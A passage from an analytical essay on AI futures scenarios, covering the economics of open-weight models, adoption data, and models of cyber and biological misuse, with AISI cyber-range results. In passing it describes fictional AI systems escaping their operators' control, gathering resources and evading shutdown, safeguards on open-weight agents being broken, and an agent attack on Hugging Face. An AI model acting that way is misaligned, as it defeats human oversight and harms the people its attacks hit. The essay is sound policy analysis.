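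That argument makes the missing combination less likely but not incoherent. As a counterexample, the office itself notes that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed despite rapid recent progress. Even if later measurements show a larger gap, a lag of several months during fast progress would still put very powerful AI in many people's hands.

In one sense Take-Off already does this. The public gets affordable systems about six months behind the frontier, and by then the frontier has passed human experts at almost everything. An ordinary person in Take-Off can use much more capable AI than anyone in Open Frontier. Take-Off still scores 2 for access, because the score depends largely on how far ordinary users are from the frontier and how few companies and countries control it. Someone studying what individuals could do with powerful AI might wrongly reject Take-Off because of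 that score.

The Centre comes closest in its own Take-off story, which has almost the same name as the British one. In Özcan and colleagues' story, a leading American company releases an open-weight agent in late 2027 and claims that it has reached artificial general intelligence. By then the model is five months old and AI agents have tripled the speed of research inside the company, so the developer is far ahead of everyone else. Variants with broken safeguards later overwhelm regulators, and the world narrowly avoids an act of bioterrorism. Earlier, though, open models cause a notable rise in cyberattacks, and most organisations cope by using AI to defend themselves. For a while, at least, the story describes the case that the Centre's rule had left out.

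A pattern across ten or fifteen stories reflects what their writers found worth writing about, so it doesn't count as a finding. Someone who read only these two sets would probably conclude that capable open models bring serious harm and that only a few people or organizations will control the most powerful AI. Both conclusions could be right, but the stories can't establish either one.

The selection also affects people who use the scenarios later. The Government Office for Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the office's scenarios. The department assumed advanced AI, so it kept the three scenarios that do the same, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It dropped Open Frontier, the only scenario in which open models perform about as well as closed ones, because of its low capability. None of the remaining three scores above 3 for access.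 A health service might care a great deal about running good open models on its own computers, but the British set never combines high capability with wide access, so selecting for capability also ruled out that possibility.

The department could have fixed this by writing a variant of Augmented Growth with access raised to 5. It would then have had to ask whether security could still have a perfect score.

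### Checking how conditions push on one another

Striking out pairs and triplets shows which conditions can exist together, but not whether they would last. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, is a stricter test because it checks whether the conditions in a combination would sustain each other.

The analyst scores how strongly each value of one factor favours or hinders each value of another, usually from −3 to +3. To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each value receives from the rest of the combination. Call the chosen value of factor *j* *z*ⱼ, and let *C*(*z*ᵢ → *z*ⱼ) be the score it receives from the chosen value of factor *i*. The combination is consistent if, for every factor *j* and every alternative value *y* of that factor,

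Σ *C*(*z*ᵢ → *z*ⱼ) ≥ Σ *C*(*z*ᵢ → *y*),

where each sum runs over all the factors other than *j*. In words, no factor has a value that the other conditions favour more than the one it has.

This example uses three factors: access to powerful AI (wide or narrow), attacks using it (frequent or rare), and regulation of open models (strict or light). The scores below are invented.

| If this is true | Push towards frequent attacks | Push towards strict regulation | Push towards wide access |
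|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access | +2 | −1 | |
| Narrow access | −2 | +1 | |
| Frequent attacks | | +2 | 0 |
| Rare attacks | | −2 | 0 |
| Strict regulation | 0 | | −2 |
| Light regulation | 0 | | +2 |

Rare attacks, light regulation and narrow access get the same scores with the signs reversed. The reasoning is that wide access helps attackers but also creates businesses that rely on open models and lobby against restrictions. Frequent attacks push governments to act, and strict rules reduce access.

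The combination of wide access, frequent attacks and strict regulation fails the test. Frequent attacks score +2 and strict regulation scores −1 + 2 = +1, so both hold. But wide access scores −2 and narrow access scores +2, so wide access does not hold. The combination would probably have passed a test of pairs, because each pair is believable. For example, wide access can coexist with strict regulation for a while if the rules are new.

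Narrow access isn't stable either, because attacks then become rare, governments relax the rules and access widens again. None of the eight combinations is consistent, because the conditions keep changing one another in a loop. With these scores, a writer can't describe a stable world and needs a sequence of events instead, such as the release, attacks and ban in Decentralised Mayhem.

Changing one judgement behind the scores can change the result completely. Suppose a ban has no effect on access because people have already downloaded the weights. The scores from regulation to access become 0. Wide access with frequent attacks and strict regulation is now consistent, and so is narrow access with rare attacks and light regulation.

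If regulation instead keeps its original effect and wide access helps defenders more than attackers, wide access scores −2 for frequent attacks and narrow access scores +2. The consistent combinations are then wide access with rare attacks and light regulation, and narrow access with frequent attacks and strict regulation. Wide access with rare attacks is roughly the case that the Centre left out. To exclude it for inconsistency, the Centre would have had to publish a judgement that open models help attackers more than defenders, and its critics could have challenged that judgement.

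With this method, the Centre's nine true-or-false conditions would need 288 scores, and the British set, with six factors at five levels each, would need 750. Experts would be guessing at many of them. Adding up the scores also assumes that one strong influence can cancel out several weak ones, which may not be true. A combination that passes the test can still be unlikely, because the test doesn't cover how the world would get there.

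The Government Office for Science has already published enough for a rougher check, which uses only the direction of each influence, not its size. According to an annex, the office expects that low capability will tend to improve security, while wide access and poor cooperation will tend to harm it. Open Frontier has all three, so its security score of 2 rests on the assumption that the harmful influences outweigh the helpful one. Slow Burn has the same low capability but more cooperation and narrower access, and it scores 4. Access may explain most of that difference, but cooperation could explain part of it.

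Job displacement in Open Frontier is harder to reconcile with the annex. The office expects less capable systems to replace fewer workers. It also expects people to give insecure systems less autonomy, which should save jobs too. Yet Open Frontier scores 3 for displacement, against 1 in the more secure Slow Burn, and its businesses often give AI significant autonomy. The office explains this by arguing that cheap, adaptable open models lead more businesses to use AI. That could outweigh the poor security, but a department that doubts it should lower the displacement score before testing an employment policy against the scenario.

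## Working out the economy

Once a writer has settled the conditions, the economic part of a scenario is a chain of steps. AI can do some share of tasks for less than it costs to pay a person. Businesses switch to AI at some speed, output rises, and somebody receives the extra income. If a scenario jumps from cheap models to mass lay-offs, readers can't tell which step they disagree with.

### What a finished task costs

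Computing can be a small part of what a business pays to use AI. In an invented example, an insurer's clerks earn £20 an hour and spend half an hour on each claim, so a claim costs £10. With AI, computing costs 50p a claim, and a clerk spends 12 minutes checking the result, which costs £4. The insurer also spent £25,000 connecting the model to its records, which adds £2.50 a claim over 10,000 claims. The total is £7 a claim, a saving of 30 per cent.

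If an open-weight model halves the cost of computing, the saving rises to only 32.5 per cent. If a more reliable model halves the checking time, it rises to 50 per cent. This insurer should care much more about reliability than about the model's price. An open model could still help, for example if it were easier to connect or if the law required the records to stay on the insurer's own machines.

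The cost of computing matters more for long jobs. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the open model GLM-5.2 solved some tasks on every attempt at $6.12 per attempt, about 40 per cent of what a closed model cost. Had GLM-5.2 succeeded in only 40 per cent of attempts, each success would have cost $6.12 ÷ 0.4 = $15.30, slightly more than with the closed model, even before paying staff to spot the failures. Two estimates of the price per task can therefore differ because one is per attempt and the other is per success.

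Connecting a model to a company's records also costs small businesses more per task. A broker with 1,000 claims a year would pay £25 a claim for the same £25,000 connection, making AI almost three times as expensive as the clerk. American survey data fit this pattern. Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by early October 2026, compared with 21.1 per cent of firms with five to nine. The smallest firms had a slightly higher rate than that, at 23.3 per cent, perhaps because a sole trader can use an ordinary chatbot without connecting it to anything.

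The review *AI and jobs* (2025) explains that economists usually assume a business compares the cost of AI with the cost of a worker for each task and picks the lower. A business may then replace a worker whether it saves 3 per cent or 60 per cent. The worker loses the job either way, but in the first case the economy gains almost nothing. A scenario can therefore have heavy job losses and weak growth without contradicting itself.

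### From tasks to national output

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the effect on a whole economy with a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from the 1970s. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. *Miracle or Myth?*, from the OECD, also takes account of how many businesses are likely to adopt AI. Putting the two together gives a formula that a scenario writer can use:

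productivity gain ≈ share of tasks × adoption × cost saving.

The share of tasks is the fraction of the economy's costs spent on work AI could do more cheaply. Adoption is the fraction of that work, again by cost, for which businesses actually use AI. The cost saving has to account for the cost of checking and integration, as the insurer's £7 does. The result is a gain in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

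Suppose AI could do 20 per cent of the work more cheaply, businesses use it for a quarter of that, and they save 30 per cent. The gain is

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent.

This is a one-off rise. If it took ten years, it would add about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. With full adoption, the gain would be 6 per cent. Errors in the inputs multiply, so if each of the three could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the gain could be anything from 0.4 to 5 per cent.

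Published estimates differ accordingly. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American GDP over ten years. *Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI will raise productivity growth by 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates a gain of up to 0.9 points a year for the United States.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) arrives at a much larger figure with a similar formula. It combines experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks with a projection of how fast models will improve. It multiplies a 19.9 per cent share of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1 per cent and by labour's 57 per cent share of costs, which gives 19.9 per cent over ten years. The formula has no term for adoption, so the result is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

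Treating the 175.1 per cent as a cost saving is also a mistake, because it is an increase in output per hour, and a cost saving can never exceed 100 per cent. A worker who gets 175.1 per cent more done in an hour cuts the labour cost of each task by 1 − 1/2.751, or about 64 per cent. Using 64 per cent in the same multiplication gives about 7 per cent over ten years, or 0.7 points a year, which is within the range of the other estimates.

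### How fast businesses are adopting AI

Economists often draw adoption as an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of what rapid automation would do to demand and wages, combines such a curve with a cost per task that falls at a steady rate. The usual equation is

adoption at time *t* = *A* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

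where *A* is the level at which adoption stops, *k* is the speed and *m* is the date when it is halfway there.

The best regular data come from the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of American businesses. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles the results, which show that the share of businesses with employees that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent by 4 October 2026. A curve through those two points reaches 73 per cent at the end of 2030 if every business will eventually use AI, but only 39 per cent if adoption will stop at 40 per cent. The data so far aren't enough to show which ceiling is right, so the writer has to choose one and defend it.

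Businesses' own plans are a better guide over short periods. Early in 2025, about 9 per cent of businesses planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that adoption at the end of June matched that figure. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys up to May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using AI within six months. On 1 November the figure was 25 per cent.

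Willison explains that the bureau has changed the question behind that last figure twice. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, instead of only "in producing goods or services", which raised the numbers considerably. In October 2026 an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". This second change seems to have had little effect, as the share of businesses answering yes was 24.6 per cent in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2 per cent in the first with the new.

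The 25 per cent figure counts businesses that used AI for anything at all, but the formula needs the share of suitable work that is done with AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on the same survey, found that 18 per cent of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Of these firms, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions. If the adopting firms employ a third of workers and use AI for a quarter of the work it suits, the adoption term is about 8 per cent and the gain in the example falls from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent.

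Other surveys find higher rates of use but also find that the use is shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

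The effects on output are correspondingly hard to find. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Danish records show that chatbots had little effect on earnings or hours, according to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026). The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* attributes the weak signal in national statistics partly to uneven adoption and to the other investments AI requires. A gain of half a per cent spread over several years would be nearly invisible in those statistics anyway, so the lack of a visible gain so far does little to rule out larger gains later. The executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

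### Where the formula breaks down

The formula starts from the work that people already do. Suppose a hospital that previously provided no interpreters uses AI to provide one for every patient. The patients are better off, but the formula counts no gain because there was no earlier cost to reduce.

It also leaves out faster research. An office that saves 30 per cent on invoicing gets a one-time gain, whereas a laboratory that makes discoveries twice as fast can keep raising productivity in other industries. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside effects like this one. It argues that even a moderate shift towards research that relies on computing power could double productivity growth.

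Finally, the formula is built for small changes. To see what happens as AI takes over most work, an economist has to say how far plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Growth models commonly do this with

*L* = (∫ *ℓᵢ*^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ),

where *ℓᵢ* is the amount of work done on task *i* and *L* is the economy's total effective labour. A negative ρ means that tasks hold one another up. Even unlimited bookkeeping is little use to a builder who has no bricklayers.

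The table gives the upper limit on effective labour after automation, as a multiple of its original level. It uses a ρ of −0.65, the default in a growth model from Epoch AI, and assumes that AI does unlimited work on the tasks it has automated and that the labour force was spread evenly over all tasks beforehand.

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers never work again | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
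|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50 per cent | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90 per cent | 35 | 350 |

Most of the increase comes near the end, when few tasks are left to slow the rest. The simple formula does not capture this. With 90 per cent of tasks affected, full adoption and a saving of 100 per cent, it gives a gain of only 90 per cent. Actual output would rise by less than the table shows because production also needs buildings, machines and land.

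### A model in which growth feeds on itself

*GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, describes the organization's growth model, which includes a feedback loop that the simple formula lacks. Society invests in chips and in research on hardware and software, which increases the computing power available for AI. With more computing power, AI can do more tasks and do each more cheaply. Output rises, and society invests part of the increase in more AI.

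*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) finds that world output can grow by more than 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires 50 to 70 per cent of tasks to be automated. Potlogea and Ho then added to the model investors who are unsure how far automation will go, AI developers who can't capture all the benefits of their research, and workers who never move to new tasks. With these additions, output still grew by 12 per cent a year when 40 per cent of tasks were automated.

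Growth of this kind depends on strong assumptions. One is that an imaginary planner makes every investment decision for the benefit of a typical household. Another is that AI with enough computing power can eventually do any task, including physical tasks that would really require a robot. The model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes its growth rates too low, and the slow spread of AI through businesses, which makes them too high.

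Some of the output is unrealistic. By default, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and the economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article announcing the model, advises against reading the results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho argue that the results should still make people less confident that explosive growth is impossible. That seems fair, though a result that survives three added frictions could still fail because of another, the slow adoption that American businesses are now experiencing.

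Economists also disagree about bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models. In one, by Jones and Tonetti, slowly improving human labour limits growth even when AI automates research. In the other, runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) collects forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth, including about 0.3 percentage points from a European Central Bank study and 30 from Epoch AI. Much of this difference comes from which channels each forecaster included.

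GATE's more basic limitation for a scenario about open-weight models is that it has no competing companies, prices or wages. It therefore can't distinguish a world where one company owns the best model from one where anyone can download it. A writer could use GATE to estimate how much output might rise as AI takes over more tasks, but would have to work out separately who gets the money and what faster research in other fields would add.

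### The economy of Open Frontier

In the Government Office for Science's Open Frontier scenario, progress slows after 2028, and skilled people are still better than AI at open-ended work. The task formula therefore suits this scenario better than GATE, in which AI can eventually do every task. The office presents the scenario as a story and gives no calculation.

In the story, businesses switch to cheaper open-weight models, which lowers the valuations of frontier developers and sets off the correction of 2028. Conflict in East Asia and export controls have made computing power scarce, and open-weight models need less of it. Businesses can also adapt these models to their own work at little cost. Closed systems still drive cutting-edge research.

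By 2030 the market has settled around competing American, European and Chinese suppliers, and prices stay low. Countries such as Britain depend less on the United States. But outside the United States and Europe, Chinese systems have become the default, so China sets the standards in practice and other countries depend on it for their security.

Technology, finance, professional services and life sciences adopt AI fastest and often let it act with considerable autonomy. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most people who lose their jobs find others, but often at much lower pay, because few of the new jobs pay well. Health and education lose few jobs.

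In this story, the link between a fall in the value of frontier developers and a wider correction is incomplete. The fall mainly hurts the developers' shareholders, while the businesses that switched now pay less for AI. The writer needs to add a mechanism, such as bad loans or cancelled data-centre projects. The Government Office for Science gives more of this detail for Slow Burn, where credit and business investment shrink and many start-ups collapse, but Britain avoids a recession.

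Slow Burn also has a correction in 2028, so a crash that year wouldn't show that Open Frontier was coming true. Evidence for Open Frontier would have to show that customers caused the crash by leaving closed models for open ones before valuations fell.

The scenario is also vague about growth. Its overview refers to a "modest economic uplift", but the full narrative describes "considerable productivity gains and economic growth". *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as Britain. Either description could fit a figure in that range, so the office should choose a number.

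### Who gets the money when models earn little

If several equally good models are free to download, no developer can charge much for one, so the savings go mainly to the businesses that use them or to their customers. The insurer, for example, saves £3 on each claim. If its rivals have made the same saving, competition will push premiums down and customers will receive most of it. If only the insurer has connected a model successfully, it can keep the £3 as profit. Its clerks lose 18 minutes of paid work per claim, which over 10,000 claims is 3,000 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs.

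Part of the remaining £7 goes to whoever integrates the model, and the 50p for computing goes to whoever runs the machines. When computing power is scarce, as in Open Frontier, the owners of chips and data centres can charge more. They could do well even in the year that model developers crash. The office expects the winners of the 2030s to be owners of capital and people in jobs close to AI. That is plausible, but making models free doesn't by itself determine how the gain is split between those owners and customers.

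### Local models and cooperatives

Thilo Stadelmann's *AI in 2035* (October 2025) starts from similar events but ends much more happily. Progress towards general AI stalls, AI start-ups' valuations fall sharply between 2025 and 2028, and open models catch up with closed ones. The damage is limited because other industries can use the data centres. Large companies buy them cheaply, governments begin to treat computing power as infrastructure, and small firms, universities and cooperatives run their own models.

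Profit in this world comes from building AI into health systems, farming and logistics. Public agencies start buying systems designed to strengthen human abilities, and a label for such "pro-human" AI becomes valuable, as an organic label is for food. After 2030, new learning methods cut computing needs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so even a community centre can run an adaptable model. Workers keep their jobs and use AI as an aid.

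Stadelmann wrote the essay by giving his assumptions to four chatbots, questioning their answers over several rounds and then editing the result. He found their outputs strikingly coherent and compatible. This is weak evidence for the scenario, because the chatbots all started from his assumptions and were probably trained on much of the same text.

The two scenarios differ on whether AI agents can do useful work without constant help. In Open Frontier, agents carry out many digital workflows as well as people can, so businesses cut staff. Stadelmann assumes that agents won't be generally useful in commerce for another ten years, so businesses have to keep their workers. Both scenarios have capable, cheap open models, so openness can't explain the difference.

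RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* indicates how much this assumption matters for growth. It compares a world of autonomous agents with one that limits AI to tools. In repeated simulations, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. The median difference was only 2.6 points, so a minority of very fast-growing runs pulled the average up. The comparison also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems of autonomous AI, whereas in Open Frontier some systems still escape their operators' control.

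Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on Stadelmann's assumption, at least for programming. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the testing organisation METR of the longest software tasks that frontier models complete about half the time. In March 2024, these were tasks that take a person about 4 minutes; by February 2026, they were tasks that take 12 hours. However, software is unusually easy to check, and most businesses would still need to supervise a model that succeeds only half the time.

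So far, employers have mostly kept their staff. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 per cent of the small businesses using AI reported no change in their workforce because of it, 6 per cent had cut jobs and 5 per cent had added some. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expect a 0.5 per cent increase. If agents become dependable sooner than Stadelmann assumes, local models and cooperatives could still flourish, but cooperatives, like any other employer, would have to decide how many people to keep.

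## Working out attack and defence

A scenario writer can break misuse down much like productivity, into a few terms that multiply:

expected harm per year = actors with access × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success.

An actor here is someone who has the tool and also wants to do damage, so a model with a million downloads may add only a few actors. Defence can reduce all four terms. Banning abusive customers from a closed model reduces the number of actors. Fear of arrest reduces attempts, patched software reduces the chance of success, and good backups reduce the harm.

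In an invented example, a hundred criminals each attempt 20 attacks a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim £50,000. That makes 200 successful attacks and £10 million of harm a year. An open-weight model then multiplies the number of criminals by ten, while better defences halve the chance of success. Harm rises fivefold, because 10 × ½ = 5. To keep harm at £10 million, defenders would have to cut the chance of success to one in a hundred.

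The number of actors determines this result only because the 900 newcomers are as active and skilled as the original hundred. The table shows how the result changes when they are not.

| Case | Successful attacks a year | Harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's release | 200 | £10 million |
| Ten times the criminals, success halved | 1,000 | £50 million |
| The same, but the newcomers are unskilled | 190 | £5.9 million |
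| No newcomers, ten times the attempts, success halved | 1,000 | £50 million |

The unskilled newcomers make five attempts each, succeed 2 per cent of the time and do £10,000 of damage per success. Total harm then falls below its starting level, despite the tenfold increase in criminals. In the last row nobody new joins, but AI lets the original hundred attempt ten times as many attacks, which raises harm as much as adding 900 professionals would. A writer therefore has to say whether open models mainly create new attackers or let existing ones attack more often.

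Averages are less useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose ten biological attacks are attempted each year, each with a one in a thousand chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. With ten times the attempts and half the chance of success per attempt, it is about 5 per cent. The increase is again roughly fivefold. Whether it matters more than all the cybercrime in the table depends on how many people one successful attack would kill, which is the hardest term to estimate.

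### Preparation time

AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to act before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. On AISI's cyber tests, the lag was 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

Defenders can use this time to look for flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* (Witts, 2026) reports that the British government was using frontier models to find vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to discover.

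Finding a flaw protects a machine only once someone has written a repair and the machine's owner has installed it. Suppose finding the flaw and writing the repair take 90 days, and the owners of half the unrepaired machines then install it every 30 days. If an equivalent open-weight model appears after 180 days, one machine in eight is still exposed. If it appears a third sooner, after 120 days, half are still exposed, which is four times as many.

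Installing fixes may be the bigger problem in practice. On 30 November 2026, the Canadian government disclosed that attackers apparently using AI had entered its networks. It explained that attackers often use well-known vulnerabilities, but that AI helps them find and exploit these faster (ETV Bharat, *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline*, 2026). Early access to a closed model does little for an organisation that hasn't fixed the flaws it already knows about.

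Some machines can't be patched at all. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't patch. Replacing an old hospital system or factory controller can easily take longer than the lag.

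Physical protection takes even longer to put in place. A few months' warning might be enough for suppliers of biological materials to tighten their checks on customers, but it wouldn't be enough to build vaccine factories or improve the ventilation in every school.

Some organisations also get more time to prepare than others. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A small company outside that group gets the fixes that others produce, but it can't examine its own systems with a comparable model until one reaches the public, when attackers can use it too.

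### Evidence from simulated networks

Most of the evidence on cyberattacks concerns the chance of success. AISI tests models on ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

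AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI had by May, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

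These networks had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The same range can be used to check preparation time directly. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. If preparation time is measured by first success, defenders would have had less than four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned release of a model that could also complete the attack. But Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

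Which measure to use depends on how easily the attacker can try again. An attacker with a one in ten chance of success per attempt has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. An attacker who can easily try again therefore cares more about the first success than about the average. Against a network with an alert security team, however, the first failed attempt might prevent any more.

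AISI has since tested models against stronger defences. On 1 December it published results from Zero Energy, a range it had deliberately secured, with no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, money would hardly limit how many attacks a criminal group could attempt.

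Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The NCSC doesn't think the results prove that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. It does expect open-weight models to have similar capabilities during 2027, so a scenario in which criminals get such models in 2030 now looks late.

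### Evidence from a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of trial that biology needs. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but not AI, while the others could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers.

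The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Nine successes in total were too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results favoured AI slightly. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. In an analysis they hadn't planned, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

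This is good evidence against a very large effect for the novices and models in the trial, but much weaker evidence about later models. In one task, the AI group struggled partly because the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, which better models might get right. Other obstacles could last longer. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see manual techniques demonstrated.

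The models tested are also out of date. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by well under a year, so anyone can now download a model that beats those in the trial on general tests. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists or groups, who might gain more or less from AI than a novice working alone. A writer who sets a scenario in 2028 could use 1.4 as a low case for novices, but would need separate arguments for any higher figure and for how many more people would try.

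### Three stories of misuse

In Özcan and colleagues' ending Decentralised Mayhem, a fictional American company called OmniAI publishes an open-weight agent in late 2027, four months after a rival's closed breakthrough. OmniAI holds back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and adds protections against malicious fine-tuning. Enthusiasts quickly write replacement software, and in December a research collective breaks the protections without making the model any worse. OmniAI urges everyone to improve their security, but few people listen.

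Professional hackers then expand their operations, and lone attackers get tools they never had before. The agents' attacks may be shallow, but they are so numerous that small companies, retailers and local governments fall victim to ransomware. In the formula, attempts rise much more than the chance of success against any one target. Governments respond with the ban on publishing large models, and NATO and the EU expand their cyber defence bodies. By mid-2028, closed developers are selling protection to small businesses that can't do without it.

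The story depends on defenders wasting the four months they had. If small companies had installed the available repairs, the same model would have done less damage. In the twin ending, A Bright Winter, large organisations adopt AI defences and cope with a rise in cybercrime. But attackers also have weaker models in that ending, because the big training run that succeeds in Decentralised Mayhem disappoints. We therefore can't tell from the two endings how much of the difference is due to defence.

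In Open Frontier, a scenario from the Government Office for Science, open models catch up gradually, so there is no single trigger. By 2030, AI can automate cyber campaigns lasting weeks, and states and criminal groups attack frequently, sometimes disrupting critical infrastructure. Western regulators have little influence over the leading Chinese models.

In Slow Burn, where AI is as capable as in Open Frontier, it finds and fixes software flaws more effectively and writes code with far fewer of them. AI also writes nearly all code in Open Frontier, so software there should be improving too. The office attributes the attackers' advantage in Open Frontier to the removal of safeguards and cuts to safety research, but it doesn't explain why defenders with the same open models can't repair their systems as fast as attackers break into them. A department could reasonably test its plans against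 a version of Open Frontier in which defenders keep up with attackers.

In Open Frontier, operators also sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. The formula misses the resulting harm unless these systems count as actors. If they do, the number of actors depends on how many people want to do harm, how often operators lose control, and how far the systems can copy themselves.

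A scenario from the Dutch research institute Clingendael focuses more on physical attacks. After DeepSeek's release in 2025, open-source AI becomes dominant, and states, activists and terrorists use drone swarms that navigate by themselves. Shortly before the European elections of 2029, a swarm that can evade jamming hits five container ships in the port of Rotterdam. The police don't know who sent it. In Denmark, politicians use the fear of such attacks to push for mass surveillance with AI cameras.

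The unknown culprit matters because attackers who don't expect to be caught are harder to deter. But the attack also needs drones and explosives, and in this story the software that steers the drones could be far behind the frontier. A ban on publishing frontier models might do nothing to prevent the attack. Physical defences and controls on explosives would help the port more.

### Would small incidents come first?

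In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that campaigners should not spend their efforts on a pre-emptive ban on open-weight models. He expects the models to cause some harm, but expects it to start small. He cites 11 September, COVID and the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as evidence that the public hates preparing for a disaster but readily reacts, or overreacts, once one has begun. Campaigning in advance is therefore worthwhile only if waiting for the first incident would be too late.

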